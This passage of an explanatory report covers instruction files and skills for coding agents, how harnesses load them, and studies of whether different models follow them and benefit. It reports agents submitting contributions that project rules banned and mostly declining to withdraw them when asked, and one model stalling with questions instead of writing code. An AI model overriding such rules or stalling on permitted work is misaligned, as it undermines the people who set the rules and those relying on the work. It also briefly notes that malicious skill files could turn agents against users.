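# Can instruction files that change how coding agents behave be trusted across models?

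## What are these instruction files, and what does an agent do with them?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and works through a software task in many steps. The best-known agents run in Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. Developers guide them with instruction files, which are written in plain text, usually with a simple markup called Markdown, and explain how to build a project, which conventions to keep or how to approach the work. Many developers write their own, and many also install files published by strangers. Some of the most popular published files are meant to change how an agent works in every project, for instance by making it ask questions before it writes code. Because the files are text, developers can use the same one in products from several companies, which run on different models.

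### How text becomes behavior

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the vendor fixed during training, before any developer used it. Given some text, the model produces a continuation, but it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. For that it needs a harness, an ordinary program around the model, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI. The harness collects text, called the context, sends it to the model, and carries out any action requested in the reply if the user's permissions allow it. The context has a limited size, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text slightly shorter than a word on average.

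Suppose a developer opens a repository (a project folder under version control) and asks for a bug fix. The harness assembles a context from the vendor's instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools, the repository's instruction file and the developer's request. Suppose the file includes an instruction to run the full test suite before finishing. After editing the code, the model is more likely to request the test command than it would be without that line in its context. The harness runs the tests, adds their output to the context and sends everything back to the model for the next step. None of this changes the model's weights, so if the developer deletes the file, the next session starts with the same model as before.

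Instruction files can only make an agent more likely to behave as they direct. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that their instruction files are "context, not enforced configuration". The harness delivers them as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. If two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic also advises keeping each file under 200 lines, since longer files reduce adherence. For anything that must hold every time, it recommends permission settings or hooks. The harness enforces permission settings whatever the model decides, so a rule can block access to a folder even if the model would ignore a written instruction not to touch it. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as before every commit.

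The effect of an instruction file depends on whether the harness passes its text to the model and on the model's weights, which determine how the model responds. The file's author controls neither the harness nor the weights. Each vendor trains its own weights, and no file format can make two vendors' models respond alike.

### Context files and skills

Instruction files come in two main kinds, and they differ in when the text arrives.

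A coding agent loads a context file at the start of every session in a repository. Claude Code's version is called CLAUDE.md, while AGENTS.md, which came from OpenAI, serves the same purpose in many vendors' products. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) describes AGENTS.md as ordinary Markdown with no required sections or fixed schema. Kearns considers it most useful for things an agent could not safely guess. In the software project Kubo, for example, a competent Go programmer would use the standard build command, which is wrong because the project's own build script supplies required settings. A large repository can hold several context files in different folders. Under the official AGENTS.md guidance, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence in a conflict, and an explicit request from the user overrides them all.

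A skill is a folder that the agent opens only when a task calls for it. The folder contains a file called SKILL.md and may also contain scripts, reference documents or templates. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only that SKILL.md have a header, with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by instructions in any form the author likes. A developer may install dozens of skills, and loading them all in full would fill the context with text irrelevant to the task, so agents load a skill in stages.

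| Text | When it enters the context | Size |
| - | - | - |
| Context file | Start of every session | Anthropic advises under 200 lines |
| Skill, stage one: name and description | Start of every session | About 100 tokens per skill |
| Skill, stage two: body of SKILL.md | When the agent or the user activates the skill | Under 5,000 tokens recommended |
| Skill, stage three: supporting files | When the task needs them | No fixed limit |

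In the last stage, according to Anthropic, a reference document enters the context when the model reads it, but when a script runs, only its output enters. This matters to anyone inspecting a skill, because an agent can run the skill's code without the model having read any of it.

The model decides whether to move from the first stage to the second. In the October 2025 version of Claude Code, according to *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025), the list of names and descriptions was part of a tool's definition. The model called that tool to use a skill, and the call loaded the skill's instructions. A user can also start a skill directly by typing a slash and its name, as Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains. Otherwise the model decides from the short description alone, so a skill with excellent instructions may never load if its description is vague.

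### An open standard, and what it leaves to the host

Anthropic launched skills for its own products in October 2025. Within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers had published thousands of them and written loaders for Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, none of which Anthropic makes. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on December 18, 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard* (2025) reported that day. About a week earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had noted skills support in Codex CLI and ChatGPT in *16 posts tagged “skills”*, and by December 20 OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation.

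By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, had integrated the Agent Skills format. Anthropic counted 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. That month it gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The foundation had launched in December 2025 with AGENTS.md as one of its three founding projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), so it now hosts both shared formats. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the skills standard. Anthropic has proposed a roadmap that includes versioned releases and security guidance for people who write and install skills.

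Wide adoption of the format means less than it may seem to, because each vendor fills the gaps in the specification in its own way. Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". The text of the files carries over between products, but tools and permissions "remain specific to the host" (Griffiths, 2026, *Build once, run on any agent*).

Products differ most in the permissions they give a skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the properties that the specification fixes for every product from those left to each product. The second group includes where a skill's code runs, how well the host isolates it and what it can access. In the paper's example, two products from the same vendor treat the same SKILL.md differently. Anthropic's API runs it in a sandbox isolated from the user's machine, while Claude Code runs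 it with the user's full local privileges. Claude Code has since added isolation modes. The standard has an experimental header field where an author can list tools for advance approval, but support for it may vary, according to Agent Skills.

Agents also differ in how they trigger skills. According to instructions Willison quoted in December 2025, OpenAI tells the model in Codex CLI to decide whether to use a skill mainly from its description, and suggests briefly asking the user when in doubt. Anthropic has added features to Claude Code that go beyond the standard. An author can stop the model from starting a skill on its own, or have the harness run a command and paste the output into the instructions before the model sees them. Authors can't count on other agents supporting either feature.

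Even a plain context file may not reach the model. Cursor does not read CLAUDE.md by default. Claude Code reads AGENTS.md directly from version 2.1.277 onward, but by default only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. A private notes file called CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a developer who adds one for personal reminders switches off the team's shared AGENTS.md for themselves alone. When there are several CLAUDE.md files, Claude Code departs from the official AGENTS.md guidance by joining them all into one text, broadest first, with none formally overriding another. Anyone comparing two products with "the same file" first has to check that both models received it.

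### Three popular bundles

Most skills give an agent instructions for one tool or task, such as filling in PDF forms. A behavioral bundle is a third-party set of instruction files meant to change how the agent works on any task. Three well-known bundles differ greatly in how much they are meant to change.

The smallest began with a January 26, 2026 post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who complained that coding models make wrong assumptions without checking them, overcomplicate code, and change things unrelated to the task. A day later, the GitHub user forrestchang created a repository that turned these complaints into rules. Agentpedia (2026), a guide site that checked the repository on October 30, 2026, describes a single 65-line file with four principles. "Think Before Coding" requires the agent to state its assumptions and ask when something is unclear. "Simplicity First"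 requires it to write the minimum code that solves the problem, with no features beyond the request. "Surgical Changes" requires it to edit only what the request requires, even if it would have written the neighboring code differently. "Goal-Driven Execution" requires it to turn a loose task into one with a test of success. To fix a bug, for example, the agent first writes a test that reproduces it, then works until the test passes.

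The file includes a caveat that its guidelines favor caution over speed. Karpathy neither wrote nor endorsed it, and the original post mentioned that a few simple attempts to fix the problems through CLAUDE.md had not solved them. The author distributes the four principles as a context file, a skill and a Cursor rule. The context file loads them in every session, while the skill may load them only when the model judges them relevant. So two people who "use the Karpathy rules" on the same model can get different behavior.

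*Superpowers*, by Jesse Vincent and colleagues at Prime Radiant, is much more demanding. It is a library of skills that together make up a complete working method, plus initial instructions to make sure the agent uses them. Before writing any code, the agent asks the user what they want and presents a design in short sections for approval. It then breaks the work into tasks of two to five minutes each, with exact file paths and verification steps, and can hand each task to a fresh subagent, a separate run of the model with its own context. The agent writes a test before the code, watches it fail, and then writes just enough code to make it pass. It deletes any code written before its test. Reviews take place between tasks, and a critical problem stops progress. Vincent's team describes these as "Mandatory workflows, not suggestions", though the model still receives them as text in its context,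 like any other.

The team supports eleven products, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Kimi Code, and requires that any update to a skill work on all of them. Users still have to install the bundle separately for each harness, because the part that loads the initial instructions into a session differs. In Google's Antigravity, a hook loads them when the session starts. In a harness called Pi, a small extension loads them and does so again after Pi condenses a long conversation.

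The third bundle, caveman, changes how the agent talks but not how it works. It makes replies from Claude Code, Codex or Gemini as terse as possible, because vendors charge by the token. 404 Media's *Companies Are Making Claude and Codex Talk Like Cavemen* reports that companies use it to limit their AI spending and that a senior OpenAI employee contributed the code for Codex support. Its creator, Julius Brussee, advertises 65% fewer output tokens.

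People most often cite popularity as evidence for such bundles. The Karpathy-inspired repository had 226,645 stars on GitHub by late October 2026, and Superpowers has about 271,000. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can leave with one click, and it doesn't show that the person installed the files. Skills by themselves send nothing back to their makers, so Vincent's team has one optional feature of Superpowers load a logo from the team's website by default, which gives the team a rough idea of how many people use the bundle. According to Agentpedia, the Karpathy-inspired repository publishes no test results. The stars do show that a great many developers share Karpathy's complaints, but the files would have to be tested on each model separately to find out whether they fix those problems.

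### Changing the model instead

The main alternative to an instruction file is fine-tuning, which means training the model further. Engineers show the model many examples of the behavior they want, or score its attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that behavior more probable. They then save the result as a new version of the model. The behavior no longer depends on text in the context, so it does not require a harness to load anything. However, only that version of the model has it. A developer cannot copy it from a Claude model to a GPT model like a file, and has to repeat the training when a better model comes out. Fine-tuning also requires either access to the weights or a vendor that sells training as a service, and nobody can find out what the learned behavior is by reading the weights. Li and colleagues list the ability to specialize an agent without retraining as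 one advantage of skills. With a skill, though, the agent's behavior still depends on how the model responds to the text.

### What it means to trust such a file

A developer who asks whether to trust an instruction file may be asking any of three questions. One is whether the file produces the intended behavior on each model that loads it. Vendors do not assume that it does, even within their own product lines. For example, Claude Code includes an audit command that searches a user's instruction files for faults, including instructions written for older models.

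An instruction file can do harm through malice, if its text turns the agent against the user or its scripts steal data. The way models treat instructions makes this hard to rule out. A file written in good faith can also do harm. For example, a rule that has the agent delete untested code is sound practice in one repository but can destroy an afternoon's work in another.

The remaining question is whether anyone can check the answers to the other two. Instruction files are text, so anyone can read them before installing them. But the checking tool that comes with the skills standard validates only a skill's header and naming. Superpowers also often updates automatically, so the version a developer reviewed may not be the one that loads next month. Even a careful person who reads all 65 lines of the Karpathy-inspired guidelines in a few minutes and finds nothing that looks dangerous won't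 know whether a model from OpenAI or Google will follow them as well as the Claude models their author wrote them for.

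## Do agents follow the instructions they load, and does it depend on the model?

Compliance is the share of applicable cases in which an agent did what an instruction said. It doesn't measure whether the work improved, because an agent can obey a useless rule, or ignore a sensible one and still fix the bug. Some researchers measure compliance by reviewing the changes agents made in real projects. Others add a rule to a file and check whether agents follow it on test tasks. Real projects show ordinary use, but only test tasks allow a fair comparison between models, because researchers can give every model the same rule and the same work.

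### What agents did in real projects

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, gathered 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) from 268 public repositories. GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made the commits while those versions were in use.

A language model first extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. The researchers kept the 6,552 that clearly stated a concrete behavior and whose effect an outsider could see in the changed files. The second condition excludes many clear instructions, such as "Run the linter before committing," because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. For each remaining instruction, another model wrote ten small checking programs and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the instruction and the other breaking it. A program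 counted as usable if it got at least two pairs right and another program largely agreed with it. This left 2,053 instructions with both a usable program and at least one real commit to run it on.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied. But few instructions were close to that average. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all. Small samples explain part of this split. Half of the instructions had three commits or fewer, and about a quarter had exactly one, so that quarter could only score 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were either always or never followed. A developer who checks a few instructions and finds that the agent followed them all has therefore learned little about the rest.

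The type of instruction matters too. Agents followed rules about the code itself 63.6% of the time on average and rules about testing 49.2% of the time, a difference that held however much evidence the researchers required. Among the larger categories, agents were least likely to follow rules about the development process, such as how to format commit messages or name branches. The mean compliance rate for these rules was 34.0% and the median was 0, so agents never followed at least half of them.

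That last result would be bad news for behavioral bundles, which consist largely of process rules, but it rests on only 50 instructions. When Voria and colleagues required at least three commits per instruction, 14 were left, and requiring five left 7. Mean compliance fell further, to 25.0% and then 21.4%, but the gap to other categories was no longer statistically significant, probably because so few instructions remained. The finding is only suggestive, and it excludes the many process rules that leave no trace in a commit.

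Mean compliance by product was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held under the stricter evidence requirements, but its lead over Codex, which had only 117 instructions, did not.

The three products worked from different instruction files in different repositories, with different programming languages and mixes of rules, so these figures can't rank the agents by how well they follow instructions. A product whose users mostly write easy rules will look more compliant. No one ran the same tasks with the instruction removed, so the agents may have done some of what it asked anyway. The figures also group commits by product, not by model version.

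The measurements are rough. When one of the researchers checked 94 of the programs by hand, only 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction required. Some errors make agents look worse than they were, such as when a program required the exact file name that an instruction gave only as an example. Others make agents look better, since many programs report success when they find nothing to check.

### The same task with and without the file

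To separate obedience from habit, researchers can run each task twice. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, did this with about 500 published skills. They work at Tessl, a company that runs a public skill registry. Their software generated about 1,000 tasks from the text of the skills, and 19 combinations of model and harness attempted each task with and without the relevant skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as judge and gave every solution up to 100 points for following the skill's instructions. (A separate score for completing the task belongs with the question of whether skills help.)

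One of the skills covers a command-line tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tool's command changed from `huggingface-cli` to `hf`. The task was to repair a script, and a solution earned 10 points if it didn't contain the old name. The agent kept using the old name for every operation when it didn't have the skill, and switched to the new one when it did.

The table gives instruction-following scores for 8 of the 19 combinations. The last column is calculated from these scores and shows how many points a model gained with the skill, out of those it missed without it.

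| Model and harness | Without skill | With skill | Gain | Share of missing points gained |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 59.8 | 88.0 | 28.2 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 49.0 | 85.9 | 36.9 | 72% |
| GLM 5.1, Claude Code | 51.2 | 85.0 | 33.8 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, OpenHands | 51.9 | 81.5 | 29.6 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 56.5 | 79.9 | 23.4 | 54% |
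| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 36.3 | 57.3 | 21.0 | 33% |
| Kimi K2.6, Claude Code | 48.7 | 60.1 | 11.4 | 22% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, OpenHands | 18.6 | 25.2 | 6.6 | 8% |

Opus 4.8 scored 59.8 without any skill because it already does some of what the skills require. With skills, it gained 28.2 of the 40.2 points it had missed, while Kimi K2.6 gained only 11.4 of its missing 51.3. Kimi K2.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 49 in Claude Code without skills, but with the same skills Sonnet rose to 85.9 and Kimi to 60.1. GLM 5.1, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached 85.0 in the same harness, which suggests that the gap isn't just due to Claude Code suiting Anthropic's own models better.

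There are good reasons to doubt the size of the gains. The scoring criteria came from the skills themselves, so an agent that had read the skill was bound to do better, and Shaposhnikov and colleagues say they expected a gain "by construction". The only judge was one of the models being tested. The researchers' employer also has an interest in showing that skills matter. Of these problems, only the choice of judge might explain why Sonnet gained three times as much as Kimi, and GLM's score counts against that explanation. The study also left out skills that need an existing repository, so it covers small self-contained jobs better than changes to a large project.

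### Whether the skill loads at all

Shaposhnikov and colleagues also told the agents that the relevant skills were installed. In ordinary use, the model has to recognize from a short description that a skill applies, and models differ widely in how often they do so. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes a test in which agents looked for flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). With the same test version, harness (Codex CLI) and available skills, GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. Moving DeepSeek to other harnesses barely helped.

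Yet in the Tessl study, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 48.0 to 77.5 points once it was told that a skill was available. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that this model can follow a skill reasonably well but seldom opens one unless told about it. A developer who sees no effect from a skill should check the session log to see whether the model opened it before rewriting the instructions.

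In other tests, too, agents failed to open skills they had available. *mimeo* (2026) built skills from the public work of four AI experts, including Andrej Karpathy, and put them in the folder where Claude Code looks for skills. The agent opened a skill in 5 of 16 runs. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) describes a case in which GLM-5 wrote a plan to load three named skills, loaded one, and failed the task. Agents that open a skill may still not follow it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of the cases where they had skills.

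These failures compound when a working method is spread over several skills, as in Superpowers. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Skill Roulette* that if an agent opens each of four skills independently with a probability of 0.6, it opens all four only about 13% of the time. They have designed a study of 20,400 trials to measure the real probabilities for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each in four harnesses. To avoid this problem, Superpowers loads initial instructions that tell the agent to use its skills, but the model may not follow those instructions either.

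### Habits, and many rules at once

An instruction is most useful when it asks for something the model would not do by itself. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow such instructions less often than others. They placed rules in system prompts, project files, tool and skill descriptions, and user requests, then checked 256 rules one by one on 60 coding tasks. To find which rules went against the models' habits, they ran tasks with the rule removed and looked at what nine models did. Where they lacked this evidence, they used human labels.

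All 12 models in the main test did worse on rules that went against habit, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points:

| Model | All rules | Rules against habit |
| - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

The spread between models is much smaller here than in the Tessl study. Largely the same rules were hard for all the models, and the correlation between one model's success rates and the group average averaged 0.80. A rule that one model often breaks is therefore likely to give others trouble too, so an author can learn something about other models by testing on just one.

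The exact percentages are less reliable, because a GPT-5.2 judge was involved in 86.8% of the verdicts, and in an earlier check its verdicts matched human ones only 69.0% of the time. When a different model judged a small sample, the two judges agreed on 62.1% of it. But the gap for rules that go against an agent's habits also appears in the verdicts that ordinary programs produced without a judge, where it averages about 13 points.

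A model that follows most instructions can still break at least one in most tasks, because each task involves many instructions. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu et al., 2026) tested eight models on 217 tasks, with an average of 33 checks per task covering instructions from every source the agent had seen. The models passed between 79.75% and 85.64% of the checks, but the share of tasks in which they passed every check ranged from 9.66% for Doubao-Seed-1.8 to 28.11% for Claude Opus 4.5.

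If Opus 4.5 had failed checks independently of one another, it would have completed fewer than 1% of tasks without a fault. It did better than that, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks, much as Voria and colleagues found failures clustering in certain rules. Still, anyone who writes a bundle with dozens of rules should expect most sessions to break at least one. These results came from the best of the eight models, and vendors have since replaced all eight.

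The harness also made a difference, and its effect varied by model. Opus 4.5 had its highest share of faultless tasks in a harness called Droid (40.17%, compared with 28.39% in Claude Code). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher share in Claude Code (16.71%) than in Droid (7.78%).

### Rules that tell an agent to stop

Most of the rules so far govern how an agent does its work. Some of the rules people care about most tell it not to do the work, or to wait for a human. Open-source projects now write such rules because they receive large numbers of AI-generated contributions. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) asked four agents to fix 106 reported bugs from 49 projects and prepare pull requests, which are formal proposals to change a project. Each project had at least one of four kinds of rule: a ban on AI contributions, a requirement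 to disclose AI assistance, a requirement to run certain checks before submission, or a step reserved for a human.

On their own, the agents sometimes performed the added steps, disclosing AI assistance in 17% to 40% of runs and running the required checks in 4% to 92%. They never declined a banned contribution or handed a reserved step to a human. However, each agent had only 9 or 10 valid runs for reserved steps, and zero successes in nine runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about a third.

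These results provide little evidence about whether agents follow instructions they have loaded, because the rules were mostly in contribution guidelines and policy files that no harness loads automatically. The agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks 92% of the time, but this was mostly its default behavior.

In the better test, Yang and colleagues copied the exact rule into AGENTS.md and made sure that every harness loaded it. The table shows compliance before and after this change. There were too few cases to measure the effect for steps reserved for humans.

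| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | GPT-5.5, Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Disclose AI assistance | 23% → 20% | 17% → 60% | 40% → 76% | 37% → 77% |
| Run required checks | 54% → 46% | 4% → 8% | 92% → 92% | 42% → 42% |
| Decline a banned contribution | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

Each figure comes from only 25 to 30 runs, so a change of a few points is too small to be meaningful. The rise in disclosure is large enough to take seriously. One sentence in one file produced it on three models but had no effect on DeepSeek. The rule about running checks had no visible effect on any model, and the ban had almost none.

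Contributing despite the ban can be defended, because the user had asked for a fix and, under the official AGENTS.md guidance, a user's explicit request takes precedence over the file. After a violation, the researchers also told the agent in the same session which rule it had broken and asked it to correct its submission. Compliance with required checks then rose to between 90% and 100%, and disclosure to between 55% and 97%. (GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest disclosure figure because it often named the wrong company as its maker.) But when asked to withdraw a banned contribution, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none of 30. Yang and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping, which is plausible but untested.

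Behavioral bundles contain milder versions of the same demand. The Karpathy-inspired file requires the agent to ask when something is unclear, and Superpowers requires it to wait for approval of a design. A user who installs such a bundle wants the agent to pause, so the conflict is smaller than with a project's ban, and these results don't justify predicting that agents will fail to pause. They do show that an agent's following an instruction to add a test is poor evidence that it will also stop and wait.

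### Does it matter where the rule stands, or how it reads?

When a model ignores a rule, rewriting the file might help. Anthropic advises keeping files short, and many developers worry that a model will overlook a rule placed in the middle. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such ideas in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The file told the agent to begin every function (a named block of code that does one job) it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so any compliance came from the file.

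McMillan varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule, and detected no effect from any of them. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. It was 63.7% without a contradicting instruction and 64.1% with one. The statistics favor there being no effect from length or contradiction, but the study could have missed an effect from position or the number of files if it was smaller than about six percentage points. McMillan tested only one trivial rule surrounded by filler, so Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines may still be right for files with many demanding rules.

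The task mattered far more. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 84.4% of functions when it built a button and to 45.1% when it reorganized a sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, with the odds dropping by about 5.6% for each further function, but the decline was uneven. When the agent built an analytics page, it marked 98% of the first few functions in reusable interface components but only 14% of the late ones, while it kept complying in page and layout files. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. If it holds, a short trial will overstate how reliably an instruction file works in a long session.

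Compliance also varied by model, even within one company. With the same file and the same version of Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7% of functions, while Opus 4.6, the more capable model, complied in 54.9%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it needed a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the model. On a quarter of its tasks, Opus 4.7 also responded with a question and wrote no code.

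Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested nearly the same rule as McMillan but varied its wording, which McMillan had kept fixed. They added the rule as the last line of real context files in 86 Python tasks from 10 repositories. One version was a plain command to add the comment, and another added the reason that an audit system needs the marker. A third was conditional, beginning with "if you add or modify", and a fourth prohibited changing a function without the comment. A session counted as compliant only if the agent marked every function it had touched.

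| Model and harness | Command | Command with reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

On Opus 5, the wording changed compliance by at most 14 points. On Sonnet 5, it determined whether the model mostly followed the rule or mostly ignored it. Adding a reason made no difference on Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points on Sonnet 5, and tripled it on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Someone who tested the rule with and without a reason on only Sonnet 5 or only gpt-oss-120b would have picked the worse version for the other model.

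The conditional version and the prohibition both scored below the two forms of the command on every model. The conditional version's shortfall was statistically significant on all three models where wording mattered, while the prohibition's was significant on Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b but not on Opus 5. This pattern may not hold in general, even for conditional rules. Tsuchida and colleagues tried one sentence per style, and Huang and colleagues, who compared different rules rather than rewordings of one rule, found that agents followed conditional rules slightly more often than commands.

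The near-zero scores in the bottom rows don't prove that those two models ignore instruction files. Both ran only in qwen-code, which may partly explain the scores, and a session failed if the model missed a single function. Qwen3-Coder-Next gained 21 points from skills in the Tessl study, where it ran in OpenHands, was told that a skill was available, and could earn partial credit. For a developer whose team uses that model in qwen-code, the cause matters less than the fact that a one-line rule had practically no effect, while Opus 5 obeyed the same rule in about three out of four sessions.

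## Does a skill that helps one model help another?

Compliance rates can't show whether a skill is worth installing. To find that out, researchers count how many tasks an agent solves with the skill and without it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGen*, split the difference into repairs, which are tasks the agent solves only with the skill, and regressions, which it solves only without it:

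net effect = (repairs − regressions) ÷ number of tasks

If a skill repairs 12 tasks out of 100 and breaks 7, its net effect is +5 percentage points, but a developer whose work resembles the 7 broken tasks would be better off without it. A skill transfers when its effect reappears in another model. Transfer can fail even if the second model obeys the skill perfectly, because it may already do what the skill describes or may be unable to carry out the procedure.

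### How much skills help on average

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, laboratory science and software engineering. Each task comes with one or more skills and a program that checks the result. The skills may contain expertise for a whole class of problems but not the solution to that task. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without.

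With the skills, the average pass rate rose 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. The gain was 11.6 points on software engineering tasks and 28.8 on natural science tasks, probably because models already know more about programming than about, say, processing scientific signals. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills lowered the average result, by at most 7.4 points. Merely having a skill file doesn't explain the gain, because when three of the combinations had to write their own skills before starting, they did between 8.1 and 11.5 points worse than with no skill at all.

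However, the 16.6-point gain is a poor forecast for a skill picked from a public catalogue, because the SkillsBench reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The result shows how much skills help on tasks where they matter, but it doesn't show how common those tasks are.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, started with 98 public software engineering skills, paired each with a real repository, and had a model write ten tasks per skill to exercise what it was meant to teach. Four combinations of model and harness did every task once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. The harness loaded the skill at the start of the prompt so that an agent could not overlook it. On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without skills and 76.9% with them.

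Han and colleagues detected no effect for 92 of the 98 skills. Four skills helped and two did harm. With a 5% significance threshold, about five of 98 useless skills could appear to have an effect by chance, so even these six results need caution. Two are convincing because their effects were large and appeared in all four combinations. One, `viper-configuration`, covers a library for reading a program's settings and raised the share of passed checks by 17.7 percentage points. Every agent with the skill used the library, while agents without it built a fragile substitute in half of their runs. The other, `asyncio-patterns`, lowered the share of passed checks by 17.0 points.

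The test ran only ten tasks per skill, once each, so it could miss a modest benefit from any single skill. It can't have missed a large benefit from skills in general, because the average over all pairs barely changed. The two benchmarks' results are compatible if most public skills help little and SkillsBench selected tasks for which good skills exist.

In a third test, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the skills in 23 SkillsBench tasks with published ones, found by searching a collection of 37,596 skills and having a model rank the candidates by relevance. The top-ranked skill raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5 from 36.2% to 42.0% and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 29.0% to 40.6%, but lowered that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 17.4% to 14.5%. The differences are four, eight and two runs out of 69, so only DeepSeek's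 gain is of much interest. The benchmark's own skills led to higher pass rates than the published ones on all three models.

SkillsBench also reports that tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Li, Liu and colleagues also grouped the skills by how exhaustive their documentation was, and the most comprehensive group yielded a gain of only 0.7 points. These comparisons are between different tasks, and a task that calls for many skills may be harder, but the results are consistent with Anthropic's advice to keep files short.

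### The same skills on different models

The SkillsBench average includes models with very different gains. The table shows four models that started from nearly the same pass rate and used the same skills in the same harness, the open-source OpenHands. Li, Liu and colleagues calculated the gains from unrounded pass rates.

| Model in OpenHands | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
| - | - | - | - |
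| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 47.2% | 13.6 |

Each pass rate comes from 261 runs, so a difference of a few points means little, but GLM gained nearly twice as much as Sonnet. The compliance tests suggested that Sonnet would gain more. In the Tessl study, Sonnet 4.6 gained about three times as many points for following instructions as Kimi K2.6 did. The harness may explain the reversal, because both models in the Tessl study ran in Claude Code. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 in Google's Gemini CLI and 19.0 in OpenHands.

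Cheng and colleagues ran three models in each of three harnesses on all 87 SkillsBench tasks to separate the model's effect from the harness's. They told the agents to use the skills. The table shows the gain in pass rate in percentage points.

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
| - | - | - | - |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.3 | 14.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.6 | 13.8 | 11.1 |

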